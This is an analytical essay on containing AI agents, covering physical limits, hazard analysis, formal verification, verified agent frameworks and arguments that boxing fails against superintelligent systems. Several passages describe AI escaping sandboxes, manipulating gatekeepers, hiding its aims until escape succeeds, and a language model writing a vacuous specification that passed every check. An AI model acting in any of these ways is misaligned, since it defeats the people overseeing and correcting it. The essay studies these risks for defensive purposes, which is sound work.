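Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, where it doesn't need to recognise other traffic. Similarly, the laboratory could put its robot arm behind a screen with an interlock, a device that cuts the arm's power whenever the door is open. The guard then has to detect an open door instead of a hand.

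Bloomfield and Rushby are less confident about general-purpose AI, whose hazards are hard to list because nobody knows in advance what people will use it for. They consider guards infeasible for systems that match or exceed people at most tasks. Their argument is therefore strongest for an AI system with a specific job, like the laboratory agent.

### Capping the loss when the odds are unknown

Bloomfield and Rushby note that if the severity of a harm is fixed, engineers have to limit its frequency. For an AI agent, engineers can't measure that frequency well. A physical limit reduces the severity instead.

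Suppose the laboratory runs 2,000 experiments a year. Without a limit on the pump, a dangerous command causes a fire that costs €2 million. With the slow pump and the small reservoir, the same command spoils a batch worth €200. The expected yearly loss is 2,000 × *p* × the cost of one accident, where *p* is the unknown chance that the agent sends such a command in a given experiment.

| Chance of a dangerous command (*p*) | Expected yearly loss without the limit | Expected yearly loss with the limit |
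|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | €40,000 | €4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | €4 million | €400 |
| 1 in 100 | €40 million | €4,000 |

The limit reduces the expected loss by a factor of 10,000 in every row, so the laboratory can see that the limit is worth having without knowing *p*. Even if every experiment went wrong, a year of spoiled batches would cost €400,000, a fifth as much as one fire.

The limit also makes testing more useful. If the laboratory can accept an expected loss of €10,000 a year, without the limit it has to show that *p* is at most 1 in 400,000. By the rule of three, this takes about 1.2 million trials with no dangerous command. With the limit, *p* can be as high as 1 in 40, and 120 such trials are enough.

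These figures assume that the limit never fails. If it failed to contain one dangerous command in 1,000, the average cost of a dangerous command would be about €2,200, nearly all of it from the rare fires, and the limit would reduce the expected loss by a factor of about 900 instead of 10,000. The agent's behaviour would also matter again. If the agent sent a dangerous command in one experiment in ten, the laboratory could expect a fire about every five years. The calculation also assumes that the limit's failures are unrelated to the agent's behaviour, which may not be true if the agent looks for weaknesses.

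### What the International AI Safety Report supports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support for limiting what AI systems can do, although it makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues call sandboxing an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do, for example by restricting its ability to post to the internet or edit files. They consider human oversight essential in some safety-critical applications, and important where a wrong decision could do significant harm, as in finance, healthcare and policing.

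Both endorsements come with caveats. Sandboxing doesn't suit an agent that has to run a pump. People are often too slow to check each decision, as in a chat service with millions of users, and their errors can add to the AI's. Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence about how well safeguards work across the many real uses of general-purpose AI. They list sandboxing and oversight alongside safety training and content filters and, unlike NIOSH, don't rank barriers above other measures. They suggest that preventing some harms may take several layers of safeguards. That is a reason to include barriers, but Young goes further and argues for making them the foundation.

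### Hazards that nobody listed

A barrier can stop causes of harm that its designer never imagined, but only if they lead to the kind of harm it limits. For example, a 16-amp circuit breaker protects a building's wiring from any appliance that draws too much current, including appliances invented after the breaker was installed. But a tenth of an amp through the chest can kill a person without tripping the breaker.

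Safety engineers reply that people can search for hazards systematically instead of relying on imagination. In one method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that they next ask whether each control action would be dangerous if it were omitted, taken when it isn't needed, taken at the wrong time, or continued for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

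STPA could have caught the laboratory's mistake with the oxidiser and the solvent. Approving the solvent is dangerous if the oxidiser is already on the shelf. An analyst who asked how this could happen would find that the order form doesn't show the chemist what is in stock. The laboratory could then add the inventory to the form or, better, buy a separate cabinet for oxidisers. A search for broken parts alone would probably miss this hazard, because the form and the shelf worked as intended and the chemist did what the laboratory expected.

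Some evidence suggests that the method works on AI systems. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied it to a prescription-monitoring system and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied it to a scenario from a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) and identified causes of harm that a less structured search might miss.

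*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose engineers use an agent to write code. It assumes the company already has sandboxes, monitoring, access controls and human review. It counts control as lost if people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

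A study using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) found that an order to shut down the agent could be correct but arrive too late, because the decision took too long or the warning was stuck in a queue. The AI developers' published safety policies examined in the study describe sandboxes and lists of permitted commands but don't say who keeps the underlying rules up to date. They name someone with the authority to expand an agent's deployment, but nobody with the authority to cut it back.

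Ordinary work can weaken the safeguards around an AI coding agent even if nothing breaks. Engineers may grant exceptions and remove alerts that have never caught a real problem, while the agent produces more code for the same number of reviewers. Reviewers also see the agent's explanation along with its code, so they may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code for themselves.

These findings make Young's distinction between "can't" and "should" less clear. A sandbox stops an agent from reaching a server only until someone grants an exception, whereas the laboratory's pump can't run faster without a new motor.

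Carlucci and colleagues identified possible problems from public documents and did not confirm that any of them occur in a real company. They also used a language model to suggest some of the scenarios, and they acknowledge that other analysts might produce a different list. Systematic analysis therefore makes designers less likely to overlook a hazard, but it can't show that they have found them all. The analysis of everyday work also doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades the safeguards, because it assumes that nobody does.

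## The case for proof, and for proving the barrier instead of the AI

Suppose the laboratory's sandbox has a single flaw, which one command in a billion would trigger. An agent that sends 10,000 commands a day and makes only random mistakes would take about 270 years to hit it. An agent that reads the sandbox's code and looks for flaws might find it in an afternoon. Months of trouble-free operation are therefore almost no evidence that the sandbox would contain the second agent, even though they are good evidence that it would contain the first.

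Some researchers want proof mainly because they want safeguards that hold against an opponent who is trying to defeat them. Tegmark and Omohundro, for example, expect every future general AI system to be as good at breaking into computers as the best human hackers. A proof covers every input its specification allows, including those only an attacker would think of.

They also argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling such systems. Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they reason that if one of its safety properties cannot be proved, there must be a way to violate that property, which a capable attacker may find.

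That argument is about whether a proof exists, though, not whether anyone has found it. The shortest proof that a safe system is safe might be too long to write down, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that there is a flaw. An attacker also might not find every flaw. But without a proof, the defenders don't know whether their system has one, which is worrying if the attacker is better at finding flaws than they are.

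Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for calculation but a weaker one for proof, since bridge engineers estimate the loads and add a safety margin.

### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. In the laboratory it would work like this:

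1. The laboratory sets a rule, for example that no program may run the pump faster than half a millilitre a second.
2. The agent writes a pump program, along with a formal proof that the program obeys the rule for every input.
3. A small checking program goes through the proof line by line.
4. If every line follows from the earlier ones, the pump program runs. Otherwise it doesn't.

Nobody has to trust the agent or understand its proof. Finding a proof can mean searching an enormous number of possibilities, but checking one is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker only 300 lines long. The impossibility theorems about arbitrary programs don't rule this out, because the agent has to supply the proof. If it can't, its program doesn't run, even if the program is harmless.

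A malicious user could still run the program on a machine without a checker. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want "provably compliant hardware", meaning chips that cannot run code without a valid proof, and drones, robots and other devices that check each action against formal rules before performing it. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys that the device needs to work. A chip could also require a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut it down by withholding them. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that some of the components don't exist yet.

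Their most radical idea is that most of the powerful AI systems people deploy would be ordinary code that can be verified, rather than neural networks. Neural networks would still do the learning, but other AI tools would then extract what the networks had learned and rewrite it as code.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) describes this proposal as part of a broader family called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues, who defined the family, grade its three parts (the world model, the specification and the verifier) by how much safety each would provide.

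A world model can be a trained simulator that nobody understands (level 1), a model that human experts have fully audited (level 3), or a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics (level 4). Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Automated red-teaming is at level 4 on this scale, and Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

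People are hard to model, so the world model can list everything a technician might do and leave the verifier to show that the system is safe in each case. The model may still be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

Suppose the laboratory's model is wrong at most once in 100,000 commands, and the agent sends 10,000 commands a month. A flawless proof then guarantees only about a 90% chance of a safe month. The true chance is probably higher, since many wrong predictions do no harm. But someone also has to establish the bound on the error rate, ε, and testing would take about 300,000 correct predictions in a row, by the rule of three.

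### Can anyone prove that a DNA sequence is safe?

Much of the argument over these proposals concerns machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus and then pay a laboratory to make it. In their plan, a DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a narrow version of this safeguard, in which a synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also describe a broader system that takes any sequence and verifies that its risk of harmful use is below a set limit, based on a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

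The broad version needs a complete set of rules for predicting how a DNA sequence will affect a person, and nobody has one. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease can take years to develop. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

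Even with perfect rules, the proof would need data about the people it is supposed to protect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from observations and allow cautiously for uncertainty. But detailed observations are hard to collect. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a brain, the data came to 1.4 petabytes.

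A third difficulty is that the proof applies to a design, so someone has to check that the physical machine matches it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that hides an extra capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. They propose protecting the manufacturing process and designing hardware that is easy to inspect.

Omohundro replies that he meant a machine that makes only sequences approved by a biosafety board, not one that works out which sequences are safe. The board would put a cryptographic signature on each approved sequence, and the proof would only have to show that the machine never makes anything unsigned, which requires no biology. This fits the 2023 proposal, which lists signature checks among the rules that secure hardware could enforce. But the proposal also refers to designs that are "provably safe for humans", so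 the broader claim that critics reject has a basis in the text.

He also points out that a proof doesn't have to simulate the system it is about. For example, a weight of mass *m* on a frictionless spring of stiffness *k* has constant energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², so its distance *x* from the resting point can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*), however long it swings. The limit on the heat from the laboratory's small reservoir works in much the same way. But nobody knows of a similar quantity that would put a limit on how dangerous a virus can be, so this reply is more helpful for equipment like pumps than for viruses.

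The signature scheme therefore leaves the hard question to the board, which has to answer it with ordinary biology and may get it wrong. It would also slow research on new sequences, because nobody has approved them yet. But it could stop someone from printing the published genome of smallpox, which is a large benefit for such a simple specification.

### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of safety methods, but he thinks its advocates claim too much. One of his objections is that language models are far too large to verify. That objection applies to plans to verify the network itself. Omohundro doesn't want to do that, and he agrees that it probably isn't practical for today's large models.

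Another objection is that guaranteed safe AI only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and what would prevent it. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing, where regulators and the public can challenge them. That is a real advantage, but documenting the assumptions does not guarantee safety.

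They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to understand only one way of causing harm, while a proof has to rule out all of them.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified conventional software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, people will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and their risks will remain. Building AI as a tool that only answers questions isn't enough either, because anyone can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. These objections are strongest against the plan to replace neural networks, which so far has little evidence to support it.

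A co-author of Dalrymple's has bet Hatfield-Dodds $1,000 against $10,000 that by the end of 2026 someone will have designed a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it can't be picked, and built at least three of them. If that happens, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one. A lock is about as simple as a physical safety device can be, so the bet is a good test of whether proofs can establish anything useful about physical objects.

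### What machine-written proofs change

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of expert labour. People have verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, but Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort "gargantuan". In 2023 they predicted that AI would soon do most of this work.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checking programs, including two that come with proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, and ran them on an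 inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt said no human understands the proof yet. This is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind, where an AI writes a proof that nobody can follow and a much simpler program confirms it.

Progress on software has also been fast. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that AI wrote code with a valid proof in 82% of attempts in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old and probably too low now.

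However easy proofs become to produce, they don't provide the specification. Even for the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers had to confirm that Alpöge had proved the intended theorem. As menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* explains, Lean code can run without errors and still not answer the question if someone has changed or weakened the statement. The check was feasible because the hypothesis dates from 1859 and mathematicians agree on what it means. Nobody has an equally precise version of "this experiment will not hurt anyone". AI has made it much easier to show that a program meets its specification, but it hasn't narrowed the gap between the specification and the world.

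### Proving the barrier

Being able to produce proofs easily is therefore most useful for programs that have short specifications and depend on only a few facts about the world. A barrier around an AI can be such a program. Omohundro calls this barrier a gatekeeper. The AI can run any computation, but its actions must pass a check that people have verified.

Control engineers have a well-known way to build this kind of barrier. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers use a sophisticated controller without having to verify it. It has three parts:

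- **The complex controller** does the normal work. In the laboratory this is the agent, which controls the heater under a flask.
- **The trusted controller** does very little, but engineers can verify it. Here it turns the heater off and the cooling on.
- **The switching rule** decides which of the two is in charge.

The switching rule has to act while the trusted controller can still prevent the harm. Suppose the flask must never exceed 80 °C. Its temperature can rise by at most 0.5 °C a second, and a monitor reads the thermometer every two seconds. After the trusted controller takes over, leftover heat can raise the temperature by at most another 6 °C. The laboratory sets the rule to switch whenever a reading is above 73 °C, and starts with a cool flask. The proof is short:

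1. After a reading of 73 °C or less, the agent stays in charge for two seconds, so the flask can reach at most 74 °C before the next reading.
2. The first reading above 73 °C is therefore at most 74 °C, and the trusted controller takes over.
3. The flask then warms by at most 6 °C, so it never exceeds 80 °C.

The proof holds however the agent behaves between readings, provided that the agent can't alter the monitor, the thermometer is accurate, and the figures for heating include any heat from the reaction itself. The drawback is that the agent can't use the top 7 °C of the range. A faster monitor would recover at most one of those degrees, and recovering the rest would require a heater that stores less heat.

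Simplex also needs a safe state to fall back on. Dalrymple and colleagues want a similar backup for guaranteed safe AI, and note that switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe. The backup has to be able to bring the car to a stop. Stopping a chemical reaction halfway is also sometimes more dangerous than finishing it.

### A backup for fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, uses the same idea with a human pilot as the complex controller. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot.

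The US Air Force has used Auto GCAS on F-16 fighters since 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots, including one who had passed out in a hard turn. The designers made it wait until almost the last moment to take over, because pilots fly low on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The laboratory also has to choose how late to intervene when it sets its switching temperature.

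This record is better evidence for the architecture than for proof, because the engineers relied heavily on simulation and flight tests. The task also suits a simple guard, because the ground is mapped and doesn't move, and the pilot isn't trying to trick the system into letting the aircraft crash.

### A verified framework for AI agents

An AI agent acts through a framework, the ordinary software that turns a language model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. In *Containment Verification*, Royce Moon and Lav Varshney verify a small framework called PocketFlow. They believe they are the first to verify an agent framework in this way.

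The proof, written in Dafny, represents the AI as a procedure that can return any action the framework recognises. It shows that whichever action the AI returns, the framework reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. The first stage of the proof shows that an abstract model of the framework always obeys these rules. The second shows that every step of a more detailed model corresponds to a step of the abstract one, so the detailed model obeys them too. Because the proof covers every possible action, a more capable AI doesn't weaken it.

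The guarantee holds only if everything the agent does to the outside world goes through the framework, with no other route to the network. Moon and Varshney also have to trust the compiler that turns the verified code into Python, a small piece of code that converts the AI's output into one of the recognised actions, and Dafny itself. The proof leaves out timing, hardware faults and bugs in the operating system. It also can't address lies or manipulation, because those depend on what the AI's words mean. The guarantee offers very little protection if an approved tool lets the agent run any command.

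In the laboratory, these three rules would let the agent call the pump at any speed, as long as the pump was on the approved list. Moon and Varshney's method also allows rules about the details of an action and about what has happened before. The laboratory could therefore add a maximum pump speed, or a rule against ordering a solvent while an oxidiser is on the shelf, but only if somebody thought of the rule first.

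Moon and Varshney used language models to write the specifications and proofs, and one of their tests shows how this can go wrong. They gave the models a template of safety properties that didn't fit one of the test agents, which looked up documents before answering. When the model could see the agent's code, it identified the mismatch and left the relevant record empty. The rule that everything in the record must be permitted was then trivially true, because the record was always empty. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three extra checks they had designed to catch poor specifications. When the model couldn't see the code, it adapted the template into a rule that did constrain the agent.

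### One more layer with holes

Tegmark and Omohundro consider mathematical proof the only information that can be trusted absolutely against a capable opponent. Other supporters of formal verification see it as one more imperfect layer of defence, because the specification may be wrong or an attacker may find a route the proof doesn't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They recommend several layers of defence, including a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong. Moon and Varshney likewise recommend running their verified framework inside a sandbox.

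The more modest view fits the evidence better and is still a good reason to use proof. A sandbox usually fails because of a bug in its code, while a verified framework is more likely to fail because one of its assumptions is false, so the two together should protect the laboratory better than two similar sandboxes would. But if the agent is allowed to run its own code and both layers depend on the same operating system, a single flaw in that system could let the agent past both.

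## The case that barriers fail against a more capable system

Some researchers argue that no barrier people build will contain a system far more capable than they are. Suppose the laboratory runs a verified framework inside a sandbox, keeps the two on separate operating systems, and installs the slow pump. Its supplier then offers a new agent that is better than anyone on the staff at chemistry, programming and reading people. These researchers argue that barriers stop being reliable at about this point.

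The extreme case is superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes as a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Nobody can test a barrier on such a system yet, so the argument that barriers would fail rests on reasoning and on how weaker systems behave.

### An AI that only answers questions

One cautious design is an AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed it in 2012 in *Thinking inside the box* and called it an Oracle AI. In the laboratory, an oracle would have no pump, arm or ordering account. The chemist would type a question, read the answer and do the work herself.

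*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concludes that even oracles are not particularly safe, because people can fall into traps, give in to manipulation or become dependent on the answers. It still rates them "strictly safer" than general AIs and notes that designers can add many more precautions.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats confinement as one form of capability control, which means limiting what an AI can do instead of shaping what it wants. *Superintelligence 13*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, describes the main methods:

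- **Boxing** restricts contact between the AI and the outside world, but the AI needs some contact to be useful.
- **Incentives** make cooperation the AI's best option, for instance through rewards that people control.
- **Stunting** limits the AI's abilities or information, though a strong AI may infer a lot from very little.
- **Tripwires** shut the AI down if it crosses some boundary, which may include bait for an AI that is inclined to misbehave.

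Bostrom thought such limits could help early in development, but Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes him as saying that nobody can expect to keep a superintelligent genie bottled up "forever, or even for a short time".

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also made only modest claims for confinement. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a more secure confinement protocol and said that it "might delay" the harm. Yampolskiy (2022) later argued that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled.

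### One gap is enough

The builders of a barrier have to close every gap in it, while the AI has to find only one. Suppose a sandbox has 1,000 places where a flaw could be, and its builders get each one right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the rest. The chance that they got all of them right is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

Getting each place right 99.99% of the time raises this to about 90%. Much imperfect software survives because attackers never find its remaining flaws. An AI that is much better at finding flaws would take away that protection.

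A breach may also be harder to recover from when the system is more capable. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, compare the failures of narrow AI to ordinary security failures, but put those of general AI in a different class. A company that loses data to hackers can repair the flaw and carry on, but there may be no chance to repair anything if a system escapes and nobody can stop it.

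Existing software has many security gaps. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares cite 2024 research that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks built around language models. Nineteen of the vulnerabilities let an attacker run code remotely. This is good evidence that those frameworks were insecure, but weaker evidence that a small barrier designed for containment and then verified would be.

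Several barriers in a row make escape harder, since the AI needs a gap in each. The harder problem is a gap of a kind the builders never considered. Slashdot, quoting *The Guardian*, reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, compared a confined superintelligence to someone "waking up in a prison built by a bunch of blind five-year-olds". Even a proof that the barriers are secure doesn't help if the gap lies in an assumption that nobody thought to write down.

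### Useful answers affect the world

An AI is easy to contain if nobody needs to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, which would make the AI safe but useless. People want a superintelligent AI to cure cancer or invent new technology, and it can't do either without changing the world outside the box.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that only one person, Alice, may talk to the AI. If the AI designs something that no human could have invented, Alice has to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand, so the AI is in effect acting through her. They conclude that people lose the safety of the box once they let the AI affect the world in order to benefit from it.

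People often mistake this argument for a claim about persuasion, partly because of a game that Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. He played a boxed AI in an online chat and tried to convince another person, the gatekeeper, to let him out. According to *The Spectator*, he had two hours and nothing of value to offer, and at least two gatekeepers opened the box even though they had been warned that the "AI" was dangerous. The *Guardian* article says three out of five did. A handful of private games with little at stake is weak evidence about trained staff guarding a real system, although a more capable system might also be more persuasive than a human player.

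The argument from useful output does not depend on persuasion. Alice could resist every attempt at persuasion and still build something harmful because she misunderstood the design.

Limiting the AI to shorter answers helps less than one might expect. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Yampolskiy's suggestion of allowing only yes-or-no answers. But 20 such answers can single out one option from 2^20, or about a million, so if the chemist uses 20 questions to choose among a million recipes, the AI has in effect chosen the recipe.

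It matters more whether the chemist can check the result without trusting the AI. Simple programs checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to trust Claude. The chemist can find out whether a recommended solvent dissolves her compound by trying a drop, but she can't quickly find out whether a new drug will cause cancer in twenty years.

Some answers are both useful and easy to check, so getting useful output doesn't always make the box less safe. It is less clear how much such answers can achieve. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* discusses whether a system restricted to mathematical proofs would be useful enough to make the world safer. Someone could ask a less restricted oracle how to build a machine that acts, but that machine would bring back the danger. Checked proofs are valuable to mathematicians, but they don't stop another developer from releasing an AI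 without a box.

### Tests on weaker systems

Developers can test a barrier only on the AI systems they have, and success with those may reveal little about whether it will hold against the next one. Waiting to test it on the next system isn't safe either, because the barrier could fail during the test. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) raises this difficulty for any AI with human-level intelligence or more. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for containers in which researchers could study such systems with some protection against leaks, manipulation and attacks from inside. That protection has to work before the study begins. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives Bostrom's argument that controls should be in place early because a superintelligent AI might gain a decisive advantage over people.

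Deliberate concealment makes the problem worse, because an AI that would like to escape but expects to fail has a reason to behave well for now. Developers would therefore see a clean record from both a trustworthy system and one that is waiting for a chance to escape.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, disputes much of this in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He argues that AI capabilities have grown quickly but continuously, so there should be many intermediate systems to learn from, and that each will help people defend themselves against the next. He finds it unlikely that successive models would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He expects real-world failures to appear and grow well before any could kill everyone.

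One commenter replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between failures that people can learn from and a failure that kills them. Another described a scenario in which systems above capability level *X* can reliably hide their aims, and a takeover becomes possible at a much higher level, *Y*. Researchers could then catch and study only systems below *X*, but their safeguards would have to work at *Y*. The systems they caught might also be unrepresentative, because they were bad at hiding.

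Barak's argument is convincing for mistakes, because a system has no reason to hold them back. It is less convincing for concealment, because there it depends on how far apart *X* and *Y* are and whether systems reach *X* at all. He also accepts that people might see the warnings and explain them away.

Extrapolating from weaker systems is mainly a problem for tests. Moon and Varshney's proof covers every action that their framework recognises, whichever AI chooses it, and the slow pump has the same top speed for every agent. To get past either safeguard, a more capable system would have to defeat the assumptions behind it, for example by finding a route around the framework.

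### A theorem about deciding harm

The title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* suggests that mathematics has settled the matter. Alfonseca and colleagues consider a program *R* that receives an input *D*, which may be as complex as the state of the world. They define two functions:

- Harm(*R*, *D*) returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm people, and "false" otherwise.
- Control(*R*, *D*) blocks the run if Harm returns "true", and allows it otherwise.

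Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute Harm correctly for every program and input. The proof works like the acid-and-bleach example. For any program *T* and input *I*, they write a program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation from the outside world and then harms people. HaltHarm harms people exactly when *T* stops, so an algorithm for Harm would solve the halting problem.

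The proof is correct, but "contained" has an unusual meaning here. A machine counts as containable only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm *and lets it act otherwise*. A computer in a locked room with no network link doesn't qualify, because the room also prevents harmless actions, even though most people would call the computer well contained.

Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that people can contain the AI perfectly, and ask whether experts could then decide when it was safe to release. Their result is a reason to doubt any perfect test for release, and they quote Yampolskiy's answer, which was never to let the AI out. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a machine without a network link can reach a network. The proof even depends on isolation working, because running *T* must not harm anyone.

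People can also prevent harm without predicting it. If the harmful step in HaltHarm is pouring acid into bleach, a guard that cuts the arm's power at that moment prevents the accident without anyone knowing in advance whether *T* will stop. The guard must recognise the harmful step, which is easy in the proof, where the step has a label, but much harder in a real laboratory.

Proving that a question is undecidable for arbitrary programs also doesn't prove that it is undecidable for a particular superintelligent machine. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can simulate any program and has at least one harmful action available, but these assumptions aren't enough to make its behaviour undecidable. A machine that simulates any program it receives but never uses the harmful action is harmless on every input. The difficulty arises only if the harmful action can depend on the outcome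 of an arbitrary computation. An agent that obeyed every instruction would meet this condition, since someone could tell it to run a program and pour the acid when the program finished. The laboratory could refuse that instruction without working out whether the program would ever finish.

Alfonseca and colleagues compare the problem to finding "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can identify them in general, but some particular cases can be solved. The case of machines with five states was still open in 2021, and an online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

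They also accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though not zero. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, nevertheless treats the theorem as part of a proof that nobody can fully contain a superintelligent AI. For Haider, complete control means predicting everything the AI does and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. This is a very demanding standard, and an AI in a sealed vault could be harmless without being predictable. In practice, Haider recommends imperfect containment, monitoring and human oversight, which is close to what defenders of barriers recommend.

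### What an imperfect barrier can still do

A barrier that eventually fails may hold long enough for someone to notice the attempt. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance each day of spotting an agent that is looking for a way out of the sandbox. If the search takes ten days, the agent has only an 11% chance of remaining unnoticed (0.8^10). If it takes one day, the chance is 80%, so the barrier helps much less. A more capable agent would probably search faster and leave fewer traces, which would give the reviewer fewer days to notice it and a lower chance of doing so each day.

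Barriers may also deter escape attempts. Suppose an agent values escape at *G*, expects to lose *L* if it fails, and succeeds with probability *p*. In a simple model, it tries only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. When *p* is 50%, it tries if *G* is greater than *L*. If a better barrier cuts *p* to 5%, *G* must be more than 19 times *L*. But the agent might wait until its chances improve.

*Superintelligence 13* says that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that a less careful developer's AI could overtake the restricted one in the meantime. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a restricted AI might still do useful work or help people reach a more stable situation. *Option control* argues that limiting an AI's options remains important even for superintelligence, although people will probably have to shape its motives as well. It calls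 it "worryingly plausible", but not certain, that only a superintelligent agent could stop another.

### Stop, slow down or use the time

These arguments lead to different advice about what to build next, but none of them is a reason to remove the sandbox from today's laboratory agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence now. They think people might one day build one with good aims, but they don't think anyone could keep a badly aligned one in a box and still get good results from it. Asterisk's critical review, *More Was Possible*, finds that roughly the first two thirds of their book repeats a story its supporters told mostly between 2005 and 2008, long before today's language models.

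Yudkowsky and Soares used to argue only that a box would fail, but they now add that developers won't use one. Companies connect their AIs to the internet, email and other software because this makes the AIs more profitable, and a company that held back would lose out to a more reckless one. This describes the industry well, but the same pressure works against a decision not to build the AI at all. Boxing an AI and not building it would both need rules that bind every developer.

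A slower pace is a middle course. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant efforts to restrain AI capabilities but rejects the advice to give up on technical safety work. It particularly emphasizes making AI systems safe enough to do alignment research themselves. If that is possible, a barrier that holds for only a few years could be very valuable. Barak would keep deploying increasingly capable systems while researchers study the failures and improve their methods.

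People disagree about how valuable those years would be. In a discussion of *The problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one commenter thought an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with AI systems near human level before superintelligence arrived. The commenter saw the main disagreement as whether to improve the odds within such a period or to push for a pause. If the period lasts a few weeks, barriers offer much less benefit.

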